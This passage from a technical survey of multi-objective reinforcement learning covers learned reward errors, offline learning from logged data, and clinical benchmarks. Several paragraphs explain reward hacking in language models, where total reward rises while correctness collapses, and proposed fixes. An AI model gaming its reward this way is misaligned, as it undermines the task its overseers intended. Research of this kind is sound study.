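A transformation that preserves the order of rewards can change which policy is best. For example, a run with rewards of 2 and 2 has a higher total than one with 3 and 0, by 4 to 3. If the network learns the squares of these rewards, it ranks all the steps correctly, but the second run now has the higher total, by 9 to 8. Adikari and colleagues prefer rank correlations because, in their view, comparisons determine rewards only up to an order-preserving transformation. Since rank correlations miss errors like the one above, a designer should also look at the size of the errors, particularly on runs from the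 policies she intends to use.

### Why training finds the errors

Training searches for policies with high learned returns, so it favours those whose returns the network overestimates. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and their learned returns contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest learned return is then an overestimate by 2.5 on average, or by 3.2 if there are 1,000 policies. Multi-objective training repeats this search for many weight vectors, so it can exploit different errors in different reward components.

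The effect of errors in a learned reward depends mostly on how they relate to the behaviour that training favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors on the highest-reward responses cause most of the harm, and that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly can still lead to nearly optimal results at moderate levels of optimisation. With a reward vector, the highest-reward behaviour depends on the weights, so a network that is accurate on fast runs may still be wrong about frugal ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that, depending on the errors, the true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

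Adikari and colleagues tested MORAL on MO-Hopper and found that its true returns peaked midway through training, then declined steadily. They attribute the decline to MORAL's frozen rewards, which become unreliable when the agent reaches states unlike those in the reward model's training data.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. MORAL also keeps adjusting the weights between the two teachers, and Adikari and colleagues report that these weights collapsed on MO-Cheetah. A similar change on MO-Hopper could have contributed to the decline. Plotting the learned return next to the true return, with the weights held fixed, would help distinguish the explanations. If the learned return kept rising while the true return fell, the agent was exploiting errors in the learned reward, but if both fell, the training was unstable.

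LEMUR avoided such a decline, and Adikari and colleagues attribute this to its regular reward updates and relabelling. The variety of its initial exploration probably helped too. All its questions came from that exploration, whereas demonstrations by skilled experts contain very little bad behaviour for a reward model to learn from.

### When the sum rises and an objective falls

A similar rise and fall is well known in language models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2023 result in which the learned reward kept rising as training moved the model away from its starting point, while a more reliable reference reward peaked and then fell.

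When a model is trained on several rewards, the total reward can rise while the model gets worse at its main task, even if each reward is correct. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a reward for correct answers plus a second reward, such as one for brevity. In many runs, the total reward rose while the share of correct answers collapsed. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern with rewards for format and length.

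Li and colleagues illustrate why with a simple model. Suppose a hasty answer is always short and is correct 10% of the time, while a careful answer is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity count equally, the hasty answer earns 1.10 on average and the careful one 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that the average course of training in this model ends with hasty answers, even if the language model initially favours careful ones. If correctness should get 90% of the weight and brevity 10%, the hasty answer is worth 0.19 and the careful one 0.83.

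In this model, any correctness weight above about 0.53 would make the careful answer score highest. In real training, however, lowering the weight on the second reward delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Standardising each reward before adding them, as a designer might do to fix a wrong scale, didn't prevent the collapse either.

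To fix this, Li and colleagues count the second reward only when the answer is correct. With this method and a reward for brevity, a model with four billion parameters solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when the rewards were simply added. The answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. But the method needs one objective that takes priority over the others, so it doesn't suit a designer who wants to offer users a choice between speed and energy saving.

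Someone who keeps the reward components separate can plot each one during training and see whether any falls while the total rises. A user who sees that the resulting policy scores high on brevity and low on correctness can reject it. These checks work only while the components are accurate. If the network overestimates correctness, every curve can rise while the agent gets worse.

### Asking about the policies that training produces

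To catch errors of this kind, a designer needs new answers about current behaviour. Mu and colleagues keep their reward network accurate near the current policy by drawing questions from stored experience that matches that policy. The designer can then retrain the network on the new answers and relabel the old experience, which removes the errors that the teacher has noticed, though further training may expose others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less.

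She can also train several reward networks from different starting points and distrust the predictions they disagree on. This needs no new answers from the teacher, but Li and colleagues point out that such networks share systematic errors. If the teacher consistently mistakes an effortless gait for a fast one, all the networks will learn that mistake and agree on it.

For the running robot, a reasonable routine is to save copies of each policy during training and have the teacher compare early runs with late ones, separately for speed and for energy saving. If the learned return on an objective has risen but the teacher prefers the earlier runs on that objective, the designer should go back to the earlier copy and add the new answers to the training data. With six policies, two objectives and 20 pairs for each, one round takes 240 judgements, or about 40 minutes at ten seconds per answer.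 The time needed grows with the number of policies and objectives, and the teacher can catch only errors that are visible in the clips.

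## Training on logged data that record the reward vector

The checks on the running robot require running new policies and watching what they do. With a real battery or car, each trial may be slow, expensive or dangerous. Offline learning avoids trials during training by using a fixed log of past behaviour. If the log records a correct reward vector at every step, there is no need to learn the rewards. The quality of the result then depends largely on which behaviour the log contains.

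### What a multi-objective log records

For single-objective offline learning, a log needs the state, action, reward and next state of each step. A multi-objective log has a reward vector in place of the reward. D4MORL, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built for this purpose, adds a weight vector for each trajectory:

$$\tau = \langle \mathbf{w}, s_1, a_1, \mathbf{r}_1, \dots, s_T, a_T, \mathbf{r}_T \rangle .$$

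The benchmark has six simulated robot tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. Each task has an expert log and an amateur log for each of three distributions of weights. Each of these 36 logs holds 50,000 trajectories of up to 500 steps, for a total of 1.8 million trajectories and about 867 million steps.

The expert trajectories come from PGMORL, an algorithm that trains a collection of policies by trial and error on the specified rewards. For the amateur logs, Zhu and colleagues ran the same policies but multiplied 65% of the actions by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65. (For the swimming robot, they also replaced the other 35% with random actions.)

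D4MORL is a benchmark for learning without interaction, but its data took a great deal of interaction to produce. A designer who had the PGMORL policies could use them directly, and would gain little from an offline learner except one compact network in place of many. The expert logs also contain good behaviour for every part of the front that PGMORL found. But records from a power station or a taxi fleet come from people who never saw a weight vector and may all have made much the same trade-off. High scores on D4MORL therefore show that a method can reproduce a front somebody has already found, but are weaker evidence that it could find one in ordinary records.

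The weight vectors in the log are only approximate labels. Zhu and colleagues draw a weight vector, then run the policy whose returns are divided between the objectives in the proportions closest to those weights. The three policies for the running robot have returns of (10, 2) for A, (7, 7) for B and (2, 10) for C, so speed makes up 83%, 50% and 17% of their totals. For a speed weight of 0.65, B has the closest share, so the log would contain a run of B under that label, although A has the higher weighted return (7.2 against 7).

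The labels also depend on arbitrary constants in the rewards. Most D4MORL tasks give a fixed reward for each step the robot survives. If this reward added 10 to every return, the best policy for each weight vector would stay the same, but the shares would become 63%, 50% and 38%. A speed weight of 0.6 would then select A, although B is better at that weight.

### Asking for returns that a policy can reach

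Zhu and colleagues also introduced a family of learning methods, PEDA (Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents), which turn offline learning into prediction. For each logged step, they add up the reward vectors from that step to the end of the trajectory. If a trajectory has the rewards (2, 1), (3, 0) and (1, 2), these sums are (6, 3), (4, 2) and (1, 2). They are called returns-to-go, and written $\mathbf{g}_t$. A network then learns to predict the logged action from the state, the weight vector and the return-to-go, by minimising

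$$\lVert a_t - \pi(s_t, \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{g}_t) \rVert^2 .$$

To run the network, the user supplies her weights and the returns she wants. One version, MODT(P), is a transformer that reads the last 20 steps. A simpler version, MORvS(P), reads only the current state and an average of the returns-to-go.

The network learns which actions came before which returns and doesn't search for better actions, so its predictions are reliable only for requests that resemble the log. A user with one objective can ask for the highest return in the log, but when there are several objectives, the highest return on each usually comes from a different trajectory, so a request for all of them at once usually resembles nothing in the log. For the running robot, that request would be (10, 10), which no policy achieves.

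Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MODULI*, used their own planner to measure how much such requests reduce performance. On the expert log for a walking robot, the planner's hypervolume was 2.70 million when they scaled the returns so that every request was for the log's maximum on every objective, and 5.20 million when they scaled the returns to suit each weight vector.

To avoid impossible requests, PEDA fits a straight line from weights to returns. If the weights for the three robot policies are their speed shares, the best-fitting line for speed is $G_1 = 6.33 + 12(w_1 - 0.5)$, and the line for energy saving is its mirror image. At equal weights, the request would be (6.33, 6.33), although B achieves (7, 7). At a speed weight of 0.83, it would be (10.33, 2.33), slightly more than A achieves on both objectives. Fitting a line to a front that bulges outwards makes requests too low in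 the middle and too high at the ends, but both requests are much closer to the logged returns than (10, 10) is.

Yuan and colleagues' method needs no line. They compare each trajectory with others that have nearly the same weights, and rescale its returns so that 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest in that group. The user then asks for 1 on every objective, which means roughly the best returns in the log for those weights.

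### Results at three spreads of weights

With evenly spread weights, MORvS(P) achieved 92% to 101% of the hypervolume of the policies that produced the expert logs. On the amateur logs, the range was 89% to 132%. The figure can exceed 100% because the disturbed runs vary in quality and the network can imitate the better ones. However, even for the tests on amateur logs, Zhu and colleagues fitted PEDA's line from weights to returns only on expert data, which a real user with amateur logs would lack. They say that fitting it to the best trajectories for each weight vector gives similar results.

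The other two distributions concentrate the weights around the centre. Under the sampling formulas of Zhu and colleagues, half of the medium-spread weights in a two-objective task lie between one third and two thirds, as do all of the low-spread weights, apart from tiny deviations. They report results at all three spreads only for the amateur logs of one task, the running robot MO-HalfCheetah. The table gives hypervolumes in millions.

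| Spread of weights | Policies behind the log | MORvS(P) | MODT(P) | Imitation with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (even) | 5.68 | 5.77 | 5.69 | 5.46 |
| Medium | 5.69 | 5.77 | 5.68 | 5.44 |
| Low | 4.21 | 4.80 | 4.86 | 4.75 |

The medium spread did not hurt performance, probably because some trajectories still came from the ends of the front. The low spread reduced MORvS(P)'s hypervolume by 17%. All three learners extended the front beyond the policies that generated the log, but none recovered the missing parts of the front. Imitation, which predicts actions from the state and weights without using returns, did almost as well as PEDA on the low-spread log.

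Zhu and colleagues also tested whether PEDA needs a separate return for each objective by replacing the vector of returns with its weighted sum on the expert log for MO-HalfCheetah. The hypervolume of MORvS(P) stayed at 5.78 million, and that of MODT(P) fell only from 5.73 to 5.70 million. When the network didn't receive the weights as an input, the same change lowered the hypervolume of MORvS from 4.19 to 2.89 million. On this task, one weighted number per step would have been almost enough to train the networks that received the weights. Unlike envelope Q-learning, PEDA never re-scores a step under new weights, because it uses each trajectory only with that trajectory's own weights.

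### Coverage as a density ratio

A log covers a policy if it contains the states and actions that the policy would visit. To measure this, let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and let $d_D(s,a)$ be the share of the log that consists of such steps. The density ratio is

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)} .$$

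Given this ratio, a learner can estimate the policy's average reward vector without running the policy, by averaging $\rho(s,a)\,\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ over the log. The ratio gives more weight to steps that are more common under the policy than in the log, and less weight to the others.

Suppose a log of 10,000 steps consists of 5% fast strides and 95% slow ones. The table shows what it can reveal about three policies. The last column is the number of steps from the policy itself that would be about as informative. (It is the length of the log divided by the average of $\rho^2$, and treats the logged steps as independent.)

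| Policy | Fast strides | Ratio on fast strides | Ratio on slow strides | Equivalent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frugal | 5% | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Balanced | 50% | 10 | 0.53 | 1,900 |
| Fast | 90% | 18 | 0.11 | 617 |

If the log contained no fast strides, the ratio would be infinite for the last two policies, and the learner could not reliably estimate how they would perform.

A user who wants the frugal policy can be content with this log. A designer who wants to offer a whole front needs a moderate ratio for the best policy $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ at every weight vector she plans to offer. If $W$ is the set of those weight vectors, the relevant number is

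$$C = \max_{\mathbf{w} \in W}\; \max_{s,a}\; \frac{d_{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)} .$$

A single badly covered weight vector makes $C$ large, even if the log covers the rest well. But no single trajectory has to follow the desired policy from start to finish. If one run starts well and ends badly, and another starts badly and ends well, the log can still cover a policy that does well throughout.

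The expert logs in D4MORL have good coverage by construction. If a log uses $m$ policies equally often, it contains each step at least $1/m$ as often as any one of those policies would visit it, so no policy's density ratio can exceed $m$. The simulated ant has roughly 70 policies, which limits the ratio to about 70 and leaves about 700 trajectories per policy. The three-objective hopping robot has 2,445 policies, with about 20 trajectories each. Many of those policies behave alike and share their coverage, but the comparison shows why extra objectives require larger logs.

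### What the guarantees assume

*Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration* (2021) introduced PEDI, which Zhu and colleagues describe as provably efficient for problems small enough to write out as tables. According to *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), PEDI takes one fixed weight vector and, among policies whose vector return stays within a target set, looks for the one with the highest weighted return. The target set could, for example, require a minimum return on safety.

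PEDI relies on pessimism. A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin of error from its estimate of each policy's return, with a larger margin where the log has fewer examples, and picks the policy with the highest result. Let $\hat{J}(\pi)$ be the estimated weighted return, and suppose that the true return $J(\pi)$ is never more than $b(\pi)$ away from it. For the chosen policy $\hat{\pi}$ and the best policy $\pi^*$,

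$$J(\hat{\pi}) \;\geq\; \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - b(\hat{\pi}) \;\geq\; \hat{J}(\pi^*) - b(\pi^*) \;\geq\; J(\pi^*) - 2b(\pi^*).$$

The reasoning is much the same as for errors in learned rewards, but the loss here depends only on how well the log covers the best policy. Poor coverage of bad policies does no harm, because the learner subtracts a large margin from its estimates of those policies.

With several objectives, this argument applies to each weight vector separately, and the learner can still pass over policies at the ends of the front. The courier from the earlier example values policy A at 8.4 and B at 7. If the log contains mostly balanced behaviour, the margins might be 2 for A and 0.5 for B. Even if both estimates are exactly right, subtracting the margins leaves 6.4 for A and 6.5 for B. The learner then chooses B and the courier loses 1.4, well within the guaranteed limit of 4.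 Pessimism prevents large losses, but it also pulls every user's policy towards the behaviour in the log.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) aims at safe policy improvement, which means finding a policy that is very probably no worse than the one that produced the log. It extends a single-objective method that copies the old policy wherever the log has too few examples of an action. Zhu and colleagues point out that this requires the old policy to be known, and that the method was tested mainly on problems with finite sets of states and actions.

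This kind of guarantee suits an operator who wants to replace one policy with a better one, but not a designer who wants a range of trade-offs. If the old policy is B, with returns of (7, 7), and the new policy must do at least as well on each objective, the learner can't move to A or C. Lin and colleagues note that both PEDI and the SPIBB method need the user's weights before training and can't adapt to new weights afterwards.

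### A penalty for leaving the log

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, build the density ratio into the objective. Their method doesn't ask the user for weights. It maximises a concave function of the average returns, such as the sum of their logarithms, minus a penalty for departing from the log:

$$\sum_i \log J_i(\pi) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[ f(\rho(s,a)) \right], \qquad \text{for example } f(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho - 1)^2 .$$

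The sum of logarithms is called Nash social welfare, and maximising it is the same as maximising the product of the returns. The penalty is zero when the policy exactly matches the behaviour in the logged data, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

FairDICE learns two things from the log: a weight $\mu_i$ for each objective and a value $\nu(s)$ for each state. For every logged step, it computes how much better the action was than expected,

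$$e(s,a) = \boldsymbol{\mu}\cdot\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\,\nu(s') - \nu(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. With the quadratic penalty, the best ratio for that step is $1 + e/\beta$, or zero if that is negative. The policy then learns to imitate the logged actions, each counted in proportion to its ratio. At the solution, each weight equals one divided by the return on its objective, so objectives with low returns count for more.

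Kim and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses once between two actions with rewards of (1, 4) and (3, 1). Without a penalty, the agent maximizes the product of its average returns by taking the first action 58% of the time, which gives returns of (1.83, 2.75). If the log contains the first action 70% of the time, then with the penalty at $\beta = 1$ the agent takes it 66% of the time and gets (1.68, 2.98). The density ratios for the two actions are 0.94 and 1.13, so the agent stays close to the log.

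Without the penalty, a weighted sum can't replace the product in this example. At the unpenalised solution the weights are 0.545 and 0.364, which give both actions a score of exactly 2, so a learner maximising the weighted sum would have no reason to mix them in any particular proportion. Kim and colleagues prove that the penalty removes this ambiguity. With the penalty, a weighted-sum learner using FairDICE's final weights would arrive at the same policy as FairDICE. One could therefore find that policy by trying many weight vectors, but the number to try grows quickly with the number of objectives.

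The product has a further advantage over weighted sums and Gini welfare, because rescaling a component doesn't change the ranking. The products of returns for A, B and C are 20, 49 and 20. If the energy component is three times too large, they become 60, 147 and 60, and B is still best. Adding a constant to a component can change the ranking, however. With 10 added to every energy return, the products are 120, 119 and 40, and A is best. In tasks with a fixed reward for survival, the size of that reward therefore influences what counts as fair.

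In one experiment, an agent had to reach any of three goals in a four-room grid, each goal counting towards a different objective. The log held 300 trajectories from a policy that moved at random. When Kim and colleagues maximised the plain sum of returns, the agent favoured the nearest goal and earned 0.086 in total. When they maximised the product of returns, it earned 0.082 and divided its visits almost equally. It scored 0.996 on an index where 1 means perfect equality, against 0.5 for the plain sum. Because random movement explores a small grid thoroughly, the log contained the steps that a much better policy needed.

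On the five two-objective D4MORL tasks, Kim and colleagues compared the single policy trained by FairDICE with PEDA's two versions and with imitation, each run under 30 weight vectors. FairDICE matched or exceeded the highest Nash welfare from any of those runs. The comparison favored the baselines, because finding their best weights required running every policy in the simulator. FairDICE needs no weights from the user or the log, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its performance depends on $\beta$ and on the quality of the data. Someone who has only a log can't tune $\beta$ by running the resulting policies.

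FairDICE returns a single compromise policy rather than a Pareto front. It also requires each objective to be scored by a concave function of its average return, which excludes users with a hard limit, such as the submarine operator whose battery lasts ten steps.

### Logs with missing weights

To test methods on logs with poor coverage, Yuan and colleagues deleted 30% of the trajectories from each D4MORL log. They sorted the trajectories by their first weight, then removed three separate blocks of 10% each to make the "shattered" logs and 15% from each end to make the "narrow" logs. If the weights run evenly from 0 to 1, a narrow log covers weights from 0.15 to 0.85, and every weight missing from a shattered log is within 0.05 of a recorded one.

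MODULI plans with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by gradually removing the noise. Given the weights and the desired returns, the model generates the next 32 states for the hopping and walking robots and the next 4 for the others. A second network predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next planned one.

When a user asks for weights outside the log, the basic planner tends to generate the nearest behaviour it knows. Yuan and colleagues therefore train an extra network, the slider, to predict how the plan changes as the weights change. If $\epsilon(x,\mathbf{w})$ is the noise that the planner would remove from a partly finished plan $x$, the slider learns the slope

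$$\frac{\epsilon(x,\mathbf{w}+\Delta\mathbf{w}) - \epsilon(x,\mathbf{w}-\Delta\mathbf{w})}{2\,\Delta\mathbf{w}}$$

for very small changes $\Delta\mathbf{w}$ within the log. Suppose the log ends at a speed weight of 0.85 and the user wants 0.95. MODULI starts from 0.85 and removes the noise in ten steps. At each step it moves the weight up by 0.01 and adds a matching share of the slope.

This is extrapolation along a straight line, so it should work when behaviour changes smoothly with the weights, as a robot's stride may, but it can't predict a sudden change. On the original treasure map, the best route is the same for every treasure weight above 0.128. A slider trained on weights between 0.3 and 0.9 would therefore learn a slope of zero and never send the submarine to the nearest treasure, however low the user set the weight.

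The table shows each method's hypervolume on the expert logs after the deletions, as a percentage of its hypervolume on the complete log.

| Task | MODULI, shattered | MORvS(P), shattered | MODULI, narrow | MORvS(P), narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Hopper | 99 | 102 | 98 | 98 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
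| Hopper, three objectives | 96 | 96 | 94 | 97 |

Gaps in the middle of the preference range hardly mattered on the two-objective tasks, even for MORvS(P), which has no special mechanism for them. With the ends of the range missing, MORvS(P) lost up to 6% of its hypervolume on these tasks and MODULI lost at most about 2%. Missing ends led to much larger losses on the amateur log for the three-objective hopper, at 18% for MORvS(P) and 13% for MODULI.

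Hypervolume can hide failures at the missing weights, because neighbouring policies dominate most of the same region. Yuan and colleagues therefore also measured the squared distance between the returns at those weights and the returns that a predictor expected there. On the shattered expert log for the hopper, the two methods had almost the same hypervolume, but MODULI's deviation was 220 and MORvS(P)'s was 1,100. On the narrow log for the same robot, MORvS(P) did better, with 1,370 against 2,420. MODULI seems to be better at filling gaps than at extending the front, and Yuan and colleagues themselves describe the extension as slight. (The predictor learned from the complete expert log, so a designer with an incomplete log couldn't calculate this measure.)

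These tests remove trajectories labelled with certain weights, but similar behaviour may remain in the data. A robot with a speed weight of 0.84 probably passes through many of the same states as one with a weight of 0.95, and its trajectories stay in the log. A harder test would delete every step above a certain speed, whatever the weight on its trajectory, and then ask for the fast policy.

### Logs from policies with one trade-off

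Many existing logs come from policies trained on a single reward. Lin and colleagues tested whether such logs are enough to learn a front. They took recordings of three robots from D4RL, a standard collection for single-objective offline learning. They kept the states and actions and calculated new rewards for speed and energy saving. The resulting logs, called MOSB, have 0.2 to 2 million steps, compared with about 25 million for those in D4MORL.

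Their method uses policy regularisation, which combines Q-learning with imitation. The policy maximises the weighted value of its actions but pays a penalty for differing from the logged ones:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,\pi(s,\mathbf{w}),\mathbf{w}) \;+\; \kappa\,\lVert \pi(s,\mathbf{w}) - a \rVert^2 .$$

The penalty keeps the policy away from actions whose value can't be estimated reliably from the log. In a multi-objective log, it can also pull the policy toward a poor action. If policies that favor speed apply a torque of 0.9 in some state, policies that save energy apply 0.2, and both are equally common, the squared error is smallest at 0.55, which may not be good under any preference.

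One remedy is to train on a trajectory only under weights similar to those of the policy that produced it. Lin and colleagues estimate these weights from each objective's share of the trajectory's return, so they need no labels, but the estimates depend on constants in the same way as D4MORL's labels. The other remedy is to replace the squared error with a diffusion model, which can represent both torques as separate possibilities. On the amateur log for the ant, filtering the trajectories raised the hypervolume from 3.78 million to 5.49 million when training used squared error. With a diffusion model, filtering barely changed it (6.15 million without the filter and 6.13 million with it).

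The best value of $\kappa$ varies with the weights, because the log covers some parts of the front better than others. For each weight vector, Lin and colleagues run the trained policy to collect 30 new trajectories and adjust $\kappa$ to increase the weighted return. They score each method on 101 weight vectors, so the tuning takes 3,030 trajectories, or about 1.5 million steps at 500 steps each. Online training would take far more, but the method is not fully offline, and it requires an environment that returns the specified rewards. PEDA had no such tuning phase in their comparisons.

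The table shows hypervolume results on the MOSB logs, in millions. Each cell gives the value for the logged trajectories, then the value for the policies learned with the diffusion model.

| Robot | Log of everything seen in training | Partly trained policy | Partly trained and expert policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 → 32.5 | 13.2 → 35.6 | 27.0 → 33.9 |
| Hopper | 12.2 → 14.6 | 11.9 → 13.7 | 14.8 → 15.6 |
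| Walker2d | 10.2 → 14.6 | 9.5 → 12.7 | 11.5 → 14.6 |

The learned front was larger than the logged one in all nine cases. MORvS(P), which received estimated weights because MOSB has no labels, improved on the log in only five, usually by little. Q-learning has an advantage on such data because it can calculate an action's value under weights not used to collect the log, whereas PEDA can only imitate trajectories that already had the desired returns.

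These results leave open whether a learner can do without coverage. The gains were by far the largest on HalfCheetah, probably because this robot can't end an episode by falling, so it can safely save energy by moving less. Logs of a partly trained policy probably contain plenty of weak movements. The hopper, which has to keep its balance, had gains of 5% to 20%. Nobody has tested this explanation. A second objective that called for movements absent from the log, such as high jumps, would better test whether a learner needs coverage.

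Comparisons between papers need care. On the expert log for the hopper, Zhu and colleagues report a hypervolume of 3.3 million for a conservative form of Q-learning, while Lin and colleagues report 17.1 million for their own version. Zhu and colleagues' weaker result may therefore reflect their implementation rather than a general weakness of Q-learning on these logs.

### Relabelling a log

The methods differ in what they take from the log about the objectives and in whether they need new interaction.

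| Method | Reward information used in training | Weight vectors in the log | Interaction before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA | returns on each objective | needed | none |
| MODULI | returns on each objective | needed | none |
| Policy regularisation, as in Lin and colleagues | reward vector at each step | estimated from returns | 30 trajectories per weight vector |
| FairDICE | reward vector at each step | not needed | none |
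| Imitation with weights | none | needed | none |

Imitation also relied on specified rewards, though indirectly. On the expert logs, it achieved between 59% and 99% of the hypervolume of the policies that generated the data. But those policies had trained on the specified rewards, and Zhu and colleagues used the policies' returns to match each policy to a weight vector. If people with unknown priorities had produced the log, imitation could not have learned from it which behaviour serves which weights.

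A designer can calculate missing reward vectors from a log if someone can write the reward function and the log contains the quantities it needs. In MOSB, for example, speed and energy use follow from the recorded states and actions. She can calculate the cost component of the battery task from any log with prices and purchases. She could also add an objective years after the data were collected. For an objective like comfort, which has no agreed formula, she would first have to learn the rewards.

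No reward function can make up for behaviour that is missing from the log. For example, an operator's log might contain no discharge above 20 kWh in one step, even though the designer knows exactly what each unit of electricity costs. A 50 kWh discharge might work as expected and save money, or it might trip a safety switch and shut the battery down for a day. The log and its recorded rewards would be the same in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the log must choose the same policy in both, and in one of them that policy is wrong. Knowing more about the rewards doesn't help, because the cases differ in what happens after the discharge, not in how much anyone values the result.

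Outside knowledge can sometimes make up for missing coverage. An engineer may know that the switch trips only above 80 kWh, or may have a reliable simulator. An assumption of smoothness is a weaker form of such knowledge, and MODULI relies on it to extend a front beyond the recorded weights. Without any such knowledge, a learner needs both the rewards and the coverage.

Before training, the designer can look for such gaps by listing the actions that a policy would probably rely on under each weight vector she wants to offer, then counting how often those actions occur in the log. A policy weighted mostly toward reducing the electricity bill may need large discharges when prices peak. If the log has none, she can cap discharges at 20 kWh and tell users that the policies with the lowest bills are missing from the front, or ask the operator to try a few larger discharges under supervision and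 add them to the log.

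## Training on logged data with no recorded rewards

Hospital records show patients' treatments and outcomes, but they contain no rewards. To learn a treatment policy from these records, a researcher has to add rewards afterwards, either by calculating them from the recorded outcomes or by asking people to judge the recorded behaviour. She also has to evaluate the policy from the records, because she can't try out an unproven policy on patients.

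### Two objectives from intensive-care records

Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, compared six algorithms on MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible collection of hospital records. They extracted patients' vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. Their two objectives were to reduce deaths and shorten the stay. They don't say how they calculated either reward, what scale they used, or at which step the agent receives it. The returns for length of stay are positive, so that reward can't be a plain penalty per day.

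Three of the algorithms each produce one fixed policy: imitation of the clinicians, a form of Q-learning called DDQN, and CQL, which also lowers the estimated value of treatments that are missing from the log. Bansal and Sharma gave these baselines a reward with equal weights on the two objectives. The other three algorithms, which take the weights as an input, are PEDA DT (a transformer adapted from PEDA) and two versions of conservative Pareto Q-learning (CPQL) that differ in how the network processes the weights.

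Bansal and Sharma scored the policies with two estimators. One of them, weighted importance sampling (WIS), reweights the recorded patients. At each step, it divides the new policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment by the clinicians' probability of giving it. The product of these ratios over the whole stay is the patient's weight. Suppose a patient who survived received two treatments. The policy would choose them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and the clinicians with 0.4 and 0.6, so her weight is 2 × 1.5 = 3. A second patient, who died, has ratios of 0.2 and 1, so his weight is 0.2. The estimated survival rate is 3/3.2, or 94%, although only one of the two survived. Over a long stay, the products become very large or very small, so a few patients can determine the estimate.

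Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a network to predict the policy's return from each state and treatment, then averages its predictions over the patients' first recorded states. The table shows weighted scores from both estimators at three weights on the mortality reward.

| Algorithm | WIS, 0 | WIS, 0.5 | WIS, 1 | FQE, 0 | FQE, 0.5 | FQE, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDA DT | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.913 | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.529 |
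| CPQL, conditioned | 0.911 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.259 | 0.323 | 0.352 |
| CPQL, adaptive | 0.912 | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.255 | 0.325 |
| Imitation | 0.904 | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.529 |
| CQL | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.590 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| DDQN | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.664 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that PEDA DT adapts to the clinician's priorities better than the fixed policies do, but the evidence for this is weak. When all the weight is on mortality, PEDA DT leads CQL by 0.03 under WIS, but its confidence interval is 0.62 wide. Under FQE at that weight, PEDA DT scores the same as imitation and worse than DDQN, which was trained on equal weights. PEDA DT has the highest FQE score at mortality weights from 0.1 to 0.7, though its lead is 0.004 or less from 0.5 to 0.7.

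The two estimators also contradict each other. A fixed policy's scores at weights 0 and 1 are its estimated returns on the two objectives. Under FQE, imitation beats CQL on both, but under WIS, CQL's return on mortality is 0.883 and imitation's is 0.045. A policy that copies the clinicians should earn about the average reward in the log, so comparing that average with the two estimates for imitation would show which is further off. Anyone with the data can calculate the average, but Bansal and Sharma don't report it.

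### What a clinician could dispute

Hospitals record deaths and discharge dates, but researchers can still turn each objective into a reward in several ways, and their choice can change which treatment looks better.

The simplest reward for length of stay is −1 per day. A patient who dies on the second day then scores −2, and one who recovers after twelve days scores −12. If survival is worth 1, the recovery has the higher weighted score only when the weight on survival is above 10/11. If survival is worth 100, any weight above 1/11 is enough. A designer could instead count the days a patient spends alive and out of hospital in the first 30, which gives 0 for the death and 18 for the recovery. This removes the incentive for early deaths, but the component now measures survival as well as length of stay. It also gives 0 to a patient who dies in hospital and to one who is still there on day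 30.

Discounting can distort the survival reward. Suppose the agent makes a decision every four hours, the discount factor is 0.99, and a reward of 1 for survival arrives at the last step. A patient who recovers after three days then contributes $0.99^{17} \approx 0.84$, and one who recovers after twelve days contributes $0.99^{71} \approx 0.49$. A treatment that saves all of ten patients in twelve days scores 4.9 on survival, while one that saves six of ten in three days scores 5.1, a ranking few clinicians would accept. Bansal and Sharma's WIS formula discounts rewards this way, but they don't give the discount factor or the length of a step.

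A clinician could also object to the period over which deaths count. If the reward covers only deaths in hospital, a patient who goes home and dies a week later counts as a success on both objectives. Disability, pain and the patient's own wishes don't appear in either reward. Bansal and Sharma used only one definition, so their results don't show how much the learned treatments depend on it. A researcher could test this by retraining with two or three defensible definitions and counting how often the recommended treatment changes.

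### TROFI

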